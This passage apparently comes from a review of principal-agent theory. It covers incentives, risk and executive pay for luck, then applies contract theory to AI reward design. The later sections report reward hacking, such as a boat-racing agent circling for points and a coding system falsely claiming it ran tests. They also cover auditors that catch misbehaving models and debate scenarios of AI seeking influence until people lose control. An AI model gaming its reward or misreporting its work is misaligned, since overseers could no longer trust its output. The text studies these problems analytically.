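| Sharecroppers | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Franchising | 0 | 2 | 3 |

(In the last row, stronger incentives mean that a company franchises its outlets instead of running them itself. Franchisees' income depends heavily on their outlets' results, while pay in company-owned stores depends on them much less.)

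Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty affects what principals let agents decide. He describes a construction company that knows how to do business in Canada but not in Armenia. It tells its Canadian manager what to do, checks that the work gets done and pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia it doesn't know what the manager should do, so it leaves the decisions to the manager and ties pay to the project's profit.

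His model shows this with agents who are indifferent to risk, which removes the usual trade-off. Suppose a manager can work on either of two tasks, whose returns are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation σ. Only the manager learns the returns. The manager also has a slight private preference for one task and would choose it if paid only for effort. Paying for output and letting the manager choose gives the employer the higher of the two returns, which on average is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, more than the return from assigning a task. If measuring output costs 1 more than measuring effort, and the private preference is negligible, paying for output is worthwhile once σ exceeds about 1.8. With three tasks the cut-off falls to about 1.2, so the model also predicts that pay for results will be more common in complex jobs.

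Some of the evidence fits this account well. Companies franchise more where outlets are hard to supervise, such as those far from headquarters. In Andhra Pradesh, India, tobacco yields were much less certain than rice yields, yet tobacco farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent, which left them with all the risk. C. H. Hanumantha Rao, who studied these farmers in 1971, noted that tobacco growers had to decide how much land to plant as prices moved, while land suited to rice was good for little else.

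Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini offer a competing explanation, in which farmers who mind risk less may choose riskier crops and can then accept stronger incentives. Researchers who cannot observe attitudes to risk would then see risk and incentives rise together even if every contract followed the formula.

Prendergast also notes that his result reverses if agents can distort the measure of output more easily in uncertain settings, because principals then have reason to rely on it less there. For example, a surgeon paid according to mortality rates might avoid the most dangerous cases, and colleagues would notice this more readily with appendectomies than with experimental operations. He also suggests that if boards rarely constrain chief executives, delegation varies little from firm to firm and cannot produce a positive relation.

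*An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and the Delegation of Worker Authority* tests his theory directly and finds that workers in riskier settings have more authority. Evidence for the trade-off becomes stronger once the analysis controls for authority. Uncertainty may therefore have both effects, with delegation hiding the trade-off in the raw data. *Uncertainty, Risk, and Incentives* (He, Li and colleagues, 2013) adds another reason for a positive relation. Investors who are unsure how profitable a firm is offer the manager stronger incentives because they learn faster when the manager works harder.

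### Pay for luck

When the price of crude rises, an oil company's profits rise whatever its chief executive does. Both sides can see the price and use it to estimate how much of the profit was luck, so by the informativeness principle the contract should depend on it. Filtering out luck also makes stronger incentives optimal. Suppose profit has a variance of 4, of which 3 comes from the oil price. In the formula above, with r · c″ equal to 1, removing the effect of the oil price would raise the best share from 1/5 to 1/2. When the same luck affects a whole industry, a contract can filter it out by paying for performance relative to rival firms.

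Studies of this kind first estimate how much of a firm's performance comes from observable luck, then test whether pay responds to that part. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) used several measures of luck and found that, contrary to the informativeness principle, pay responded as much to a lucky dollar as to any other. Their explanation is skimming, in which chief executives capture the process that sets their pay. The paper's subtitle, "The Ones Without Principals Are", refers to the firms they blame, where nobody effectively represents the shareholders. Aggarwal and Samwick likewise found little sign that firms judged executives against those at competing firms.

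Several economists have replied that paying for luck can be efficient. A boom may raise what rival firms would offer a chief executive. This raises U in the model, so pay must rise to keep the executive. Effort may also achieve more in good times. The industry's success then changes what can be inferred about effort from a firm's own result, so it would be wrong simply to subtract the industry's success from that result.

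DeVaro, Kim and Vikander (2013), in *Evidence for Relational Contracts in CEO Bonus Compensation*, study bonuses that a firm promises but no court would enforce. Such a promise is credible only if the firm would lose more by breaking it than by paying. When good times tend to last, the firm has more to lose in good times and can promise a larger bonus. In their data on American chief executives, annual bonuses vary with luck in the way this theory predicts. Edmans and Gabaix (2015), in *Executive Compensation*, argue more generally that older contract theories explain executive pay poorly but newer ones can explain it, so common practices need not be inefficient.

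Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn reported in 2006 that firms rewarded chief executives for good luck without penalising them equally for bad luck, which for a time seemed to be the best evidence for skimming. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, reproduced that result with the usual method but found that it disappeared in data from 2002 to 2014 and after small changes to the method. They count at least 17 choices that a researcher has to make in such a test, most with several reasonable options. Across more than 200 combinations of these choices, fewer than 3% showed a statistically significant asymmetry of the reported kind at the 10% level, where chance alone would produce about 5%. They found no such asymmetry at badly governed firms either. This removes one argument for skimming but leaves in place the original finding that chief executives' pay rises and falls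 with luck.

*Relative Performance Evaluation, Pay-for-Luck, and Double-Dipping in CEO Compensation* (Danis, 2015) summarises a study with contrary evidence. In it, chief executives are paid either for luck or for performance relative to rivals, whichever brings them more, and the worst results barely affect their pay. The pattern is stronger at firms with strong corporate governance, although it resembles skimming, which should be hardest at those firms.

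Shocks to the economy travel along supply chains and reach some industries more than others. Wu, Ieong and Thomas (2025), in *Exposures to Common Shocks Along Supply Chains and Relative Performance Evaluation*, find that firms in the more exposed industries, those upstream or at the centre of the network, use relative pay more often and base a larger fraction of pay on it. The theory predicts this, although a firm's place in the network may be correlated with other differences that affect pay. De Angelis and Grinstein (2019), in *Relative Performance Evaluation in CEO Compensation*, favour a different explanation, that outperforming rivals is a sign of ability and firms reward it to keep talented executives whom others would like to hire.

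### Why contracts leave signals out

A contract can omit an informative signal without refuting the informativeness principle, because the theorem assumes that the signal is free. A board that wants to use relative performance has to choose a group of comparable firms, defend the choice, and revise it when one of them merges or fails. This work may cost more than the signal is worth.

Boards can also use a signal without writing it into the contract. After a year when every rival prospered, they might cut a discretionary bonus or replace the chief executive. Studies of total pay should detect the smaller bonus but can miss the dismissal. Daniel and colleagues, for instance, exclude years when the chief executive changed, because pay then covers only part of a year.

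The agent may be able to influence the signal. An executive paid for beating rivals gains from being compared with weak ones and from harming strong ones, for example by starting a price war that hurts everyone. Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen therefore study relative pay together with competition and market power. The form of the contract can also limit the use of an informative signal. Ordinary shares move with the whole market, so a firm that pays in shares pays for luck unless it adjusts the award. If pay is already at a contractual floor, an informative signal may not change it.

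The first of the three predictions has the strongest support, at least for simple work that an employer can count and check, but whether it holds for other work is in doubt. The claim that noise weakens incentives fails as a general description of contracts and may hold only among jobs with similar authority. Chief executives do receive pay for luck, and economists disagree mostly about whether shareholders have good reason to allow this.

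## What the results say about setting objectives for AI systems

Designers of AI systems face a version of the principal's problem. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the behaviour a system tries, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The designer usually cannot inspect everything the system does and has to rely on the score, as an employer who cannot observe effort relies on results. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the designer to the principal, the AI system to the agent, and the reward function to the contract.

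Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored. The system learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Contracts between people go wrong in similar ways, because nobody can foresee and describe every circumstance. Economists call such contracts incomplete, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty reward functions are just as routine and largely unavoidable. But law and custom fill some of the gaps in contracts between people. A worker paid per box will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom penalise breaking it, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase.

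### Where the parallel strains

Workers have their own aims before they sign a contract, and pay gives them a reason to serve the principal's aims. A reward function shapes the AI system's own aims. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, regards this as a key difference, since an AI system has no inherent values and its objectives come from programming. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept the point but argue that a conflict of interest reappears whenever the reward function departs from what people want. Training then leads the system to pursue the reward at the expense of what people want.

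Training also involves no wage. The system cannot spend its reward or turn the job down, so the participation constraint has no obvious counterpart. Risk aversion need not have one either. If training maximizes only the average score, a certain score of 1 is equivalent to an even chance of 0 or 2. This removes the cost of risk that is central to the basic model. Without that cost, and with no floor on the agent's losses, the principal could sell the agent the project.

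Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat giving an AI system the true human utility function as the equivalent of "selling the firm". A sale between people works because the buyer collects whatever the project earns, so nobody has to describe the returns in advance. An AI designer would have to describe them, and doing so completely would already solve the problem of specifying the objective. As a more modest practical step, they suggest that a system that tags photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the size of the network, advertising revenue or the absence of bad publicity. These measures would probably have reflected the damage when Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, but they are still only proxies for what people value.

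The theory applies more literally when a customer pays a company for an AI system's work. A provider that charges by the token (a fragment of text) profits from wordy answers, and one that charges a flat subscription profits from using a cheaper model. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, describe an experiment in which the user wants the provider to choose the best of three models but cannot see which one it used. The answer's length gives the user some evidence of the choice for free, and the user can pay for more evidence by comparing the answer with a stronger model's. Under the best contract, the user checks only short answers, paying $0.47 if they compare well, and pays $0.03 for long ones. This leaves the user 14% better off than the best contract that relies on length alone.

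In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), the provider chooses both the model and the number of tokens and is paid a share of the output's value. With a single model, the best share is the square root of the smallest share at which the provider would do any work. If that minimum is 0.04, the customer should offer 0.2, and quality then reaches 80% of the model's ceiling. The agent here is a business with costs and revenue, so the economic assumptions apply with little change. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen say it is "less clear" how AI agents themselves respond to incentives, because that depends on how developers trained them.

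### From informative signals to rewards

AI researchers have mostly used parts of contract theory other than Holmström's 1979 theorem. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) compares a common training method, which scores each answer relative to others in its group, with contracts that pay workers for beating their colleagues. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) comes closer to the theorem. It models a principal who watches an AI agent through logs, tests and other monitors, and who uses these signals to decide whether the agent keeps its access rather than how to score it in training. Any lesson about reward design drawn from the theorem is therefore an inference.

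The results most directly imply that a reward function should use evidence about how the system worked as well as its final output. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that standard training on human preferences scores only text. Suppose a user asks a coding system to run the tests before it submits a program. The system can report that it ran them whether or not it did, but a log of its commands would show the difference. In Holmström's terms, the log is informative because it provides evidence about the system's behaviour that the report does not.

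His proof does not carry over directly, since it relies on the agent's aversion to risk. Noise is a problem in training for a different reason. Many methods use a limited sample of scored attempts to estimate how to adjust the system, and variation in the score unrelated to behaviour makes that estimate less accurate. Averaging out an uninformative signal leaves the expected adjustment unchanged and makes it vary less, much as Holmström's replacement contract leaves incentives unchanged and removes risk. Including an informative signal such as the log does more, because it separates behaviours that would otherwise earn the same score. This assumes that the system cannot forge the log. If it could shape every measure at will, the result on agents who fine-tune all their measures would be more relevant, and it supports scoring only outcomes that the designer values.

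### Rewarding what the designer can measure

Writers on AI most often use a result about agents with several tasks. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for scores draws effort away from what the tests leave out.

Suppose the test is perfectly accurate and nothing measures the other kind of teaching. Their formula for the best reward per unit of basic skills then reduces to

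B₁ − d · B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more of the tested and untested teaching, and d is how much untested teaching each extra unit of tested teaching displaces. If both kinds are worth 1 and d is 0.5, the best reward is 0.5, half of what the skill is worth. If untested teaching is worth 2, the best reward is zero. Noise in the test lowers a positive reward further.

Sometimes it is best not to reward performance at all, even when the agent is indifferent to risk. Holmström and Milgrom prove this for a builder who can divide attention between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and care, which the customer cannot. A job done with no care is worthless. Any bonus for speed would lead the builder to spend all their attention on speed, so the customer should pay a fixed wage. The proof assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus and, on a fixed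 wage, is willing to divide attention as the customer asks.

The result does not depend on the agent being risk-averse, so it applies to AI more easily than most of the theory does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply it to a self-driving car whose designer can reward speed reliably but can reward cooperation with other drivers only unreliably. A strong reward for speed could outweigh the weak one for cooperation, so the designer may have to reward speed less than its value alone would justify.

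Holmström's advice to use every informative signal rests on a theorem about an agent with a single effort to choose, where a signal about that effort can only help a principal who uses it well. With two tasks, paying for a signal of one also changes how much the agent does of the other, so rewarding test scores can hurt the principal even though they are informative about basic teaching. A designer should therefore look first for evidence about the neglected task. Holmström and Milgrom find that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as competing activities become harder to measure, so better evidence about cooperation would also allow a stronger reward for speed.

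Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn this into a model of AI training. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the designer wanted. In their model, a system divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and an evaluation scores only some of them. A fraction λ of the system's motive comes from the evaluation and the rest from what the designer values. If the designer gives a quality weight w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the system acts as if the weight were

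λ · r + (1 − λ) · w for a scored quality, and (1 − λ) · w for an unscored one.

The designer values two qualities equally, with w = 1 for each. Each quality equals the square root of the effort it receives, total effort is 1, and the evaluation scores only the first quality. With λ = 0.5 and r = 1, the weights on the two qualities are 1 and 0.5. Because each quality is the square root of its effort, effort is proportional to the squares of the weights, so it splits 0.8 to 0.2 instead of 0.5 to 0.5.

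| Share of motive from the evaluation | Reward weight on the first quality | Effort on first / second | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.59 / 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.09 |

Wang and Huang prove that when the evaluation misses some qualities and supplies part of the system's motive, the system neglects those qualities and total value falls. They assume this mixed motive rather than derive it from how training works. The assumption matters most in the third row, where a weaker reward nearly restores the ideal split because the system already cares about both qualities and always uses all its effort. A designer who relied on the reward to produce useful behaviour in the first place would lose more by weakening it.

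Wang and Huang also argue that the problem worsens as systems gain tools, because every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If each tool adds one quality to check and a tenth of the pairs add one more each, 10 tools give 14.5 qualities and 100 tools give 595. The coverage of an evaluation that checks one quality per tool would then fall from 69% to 17%. They conclude that distortion grows without bound, but this does not follow from falling coverage. In the example with λ = 0.5, extended to many equal qualities, the loss peaks at about 6% when the evaluation covers a third of them and shrinks to 0.5% at 1% coverage, because an evaluation that covers so little diverts little effort.

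### Penalties and auditors

Designers can also punish bad behaviour when they catch it. In Mirrlees's example, rare but severe penalties came close to the first-best, on the assumption that the principal would always impose them. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, drop that assumption by making the inspector a second agent with its own rewards. A solver behaves well or badly, and an auditor decides whether to check. In equilibrium,

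share of good behaviour = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

The auditor earns r_catch for catching bad behaviour, and loses r_audit for each check and r_fp for a false alarm. The solver gains Ω from behaving badly. It receives r_A if it passes an audit or is not audited, and r_M, which can be negative, if the auditor catches it.

If r_catch is 1, r_audit is 0.1, r_fp is 0.2 and Ω is 1, the solver behaves well 75% of the time. With a penalty of 2 for being caught, the auditor checks half the time. Raising the penalty to 10 cuts the audit rate to 10% but leaves good behaviour at 75%. The harsher penalty deters the solver at first, but the auditor then finds less bad behaviour and checks less often, until bad behaviour is worthwhile again. Raising r_catch, the auditor's reward for a catch, to 2 would increase good behaviour to about 86%.

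Training may not settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards as it proceeds. A controller chooses one of eight sets of rewards, trains both agents for a while, measures the results by the designer's own values and chooses again. It favours sets that have worked well but keeps trying those with little data so far.

The method was tested on programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The solver wrote code or declined to answer, and the auditor looked for a test that the code would fail. The hallucination rate was the number of wrong programs divided by the number of all the solver's responses, including those where it declined to answer. Over 80 rounds, this rate fell from 0.619 to 0.286. With fixed rewards, or with the solver trained alone, it ended between 0.598 and 0.622.

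On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the rate was 0.5675, against 0.8400 for a simple fixed reward. Part of this gain came from the system declining to answer much more often, and it solved fewer problems overall than under the fixed reward. When it did answer, it was right more often than the alternatives. The experiment used one training run per method. It compared ways of choosing rewards, so it did not test the prediction that harsher penalties reduce auditing.

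### Whether models respond to incentives

These models assume that AI systems respond predictably to incentives. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should measure this response, because a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) measures it with a game based on Holmström's 1982 model of teams, in which each member bears the full cost of effort but receives only part of the benefit.

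In the game, a language model can answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and discover a hidden danger facing its partner at a cost k. Finding the danger leads to team success, which is worth 1 in total, and the model receives a share α of that. Helping therefore gives the model a higher payoff only if α exceeds 0.35 + k. If k is 0.10, a model that maximised its own payoff would help only when its share was above 0.45.

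Malenfant put 3,015 such decisions to each model, with varying shares and nine levels of cost. Three models switched close to the predicted threshold, with average errors of 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just too low and always helped when it was just high enough.

Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping lowered its payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of these decisions, but in only 14.8% of those just below the threshold where helping becomes worthwhile, so it must have helped more often in some cases where it lost more. The models' explanations sometimes mentioned the loss and gave priority to the partner's safety. But in a freer version of the game, where the partner was another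 model instead of a script, Fable 5 looked for the danger 55.6% of the time when looking was free, 5.6% when it reduced its payoff by 0.15, and never when it reduced its payoff by 0.40. A model's response to incentives in one setting may therefore reveal little about its response in another.

Malenfant included the game's payoffs in a task for already trained models. The results therefore show how models act on incentives they can read, not how a reward function shapes them during training.

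In another of Malenfant's experiments, optimising a score did change behaviour. An automatic method rewrote the instructions for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score in the game. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the model's use of the costly search fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the game, where the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant removed the pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. A different method gave credit for a search only if it contributed to the outcome, and models tuned this way kept searching whether the pattern was present, removed or reversed. This fits the inference from the informativeness theorem, since the outcome alone did not show whether a model had searched or guessed.

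### How far the theory reaches

Economists and AI researchers have also argued about whether agency theory can be used to judge how dangerous advanced AI might be. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual catastrophe in which capable systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, some come to seek influence, and people eventually lose control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this scenario does not fit the large literature on agency problems. Models in that literature usually assume perfectly rational agents and typically imply modest rents and losses. He suggested that a twelve-year-old monarch would not obviously be worse off with more capable advisers. Hanson put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different.

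Stuart Armstrong answered in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* with examples of child monarchs, including Edward V of England, whose protectors did depose them. He argues that economists find modest losses because they study settings where strong institutions detect and punish the worst abuses. The agency literature does not establish whether institutions could do this to powerful AI systems. The historical cases show that an adviser can betray a ruler completely, but not that more capable advisers are more likely to do so. One reader of Armstrong's essay pointed out that showing this would require comparing how often child and adult rulers fell.

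By 2020 the dispute had extended to the models' assumptions about what the principal knows. The incentive constraint compares the action the principal wants with every other action the agent might choose, so the principal must know what those actions are. Many fears about AI concern actions the designer never thought of, such as the boat's circling, which OpenAI's designers did not foresee. The models rule out such surprises by assumption, so they cannot be evidence that surprises are rare.

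Hanson responded that people who delegate to other people are often unaware of what their agents could do. He argued that if leaving this unawareness out made the models miss a large part of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to include it. In his view, those who think it is decisive for AI should either show that AI differs from ordinary cases in kind or scale, or build the better models themselves. Economists have built a few models that include unawareness, but the harm in them follows almost directly from assuming that the agent knows of a damaging action and the principal does not. These models cannot show how likely an AI system is to find such an action.
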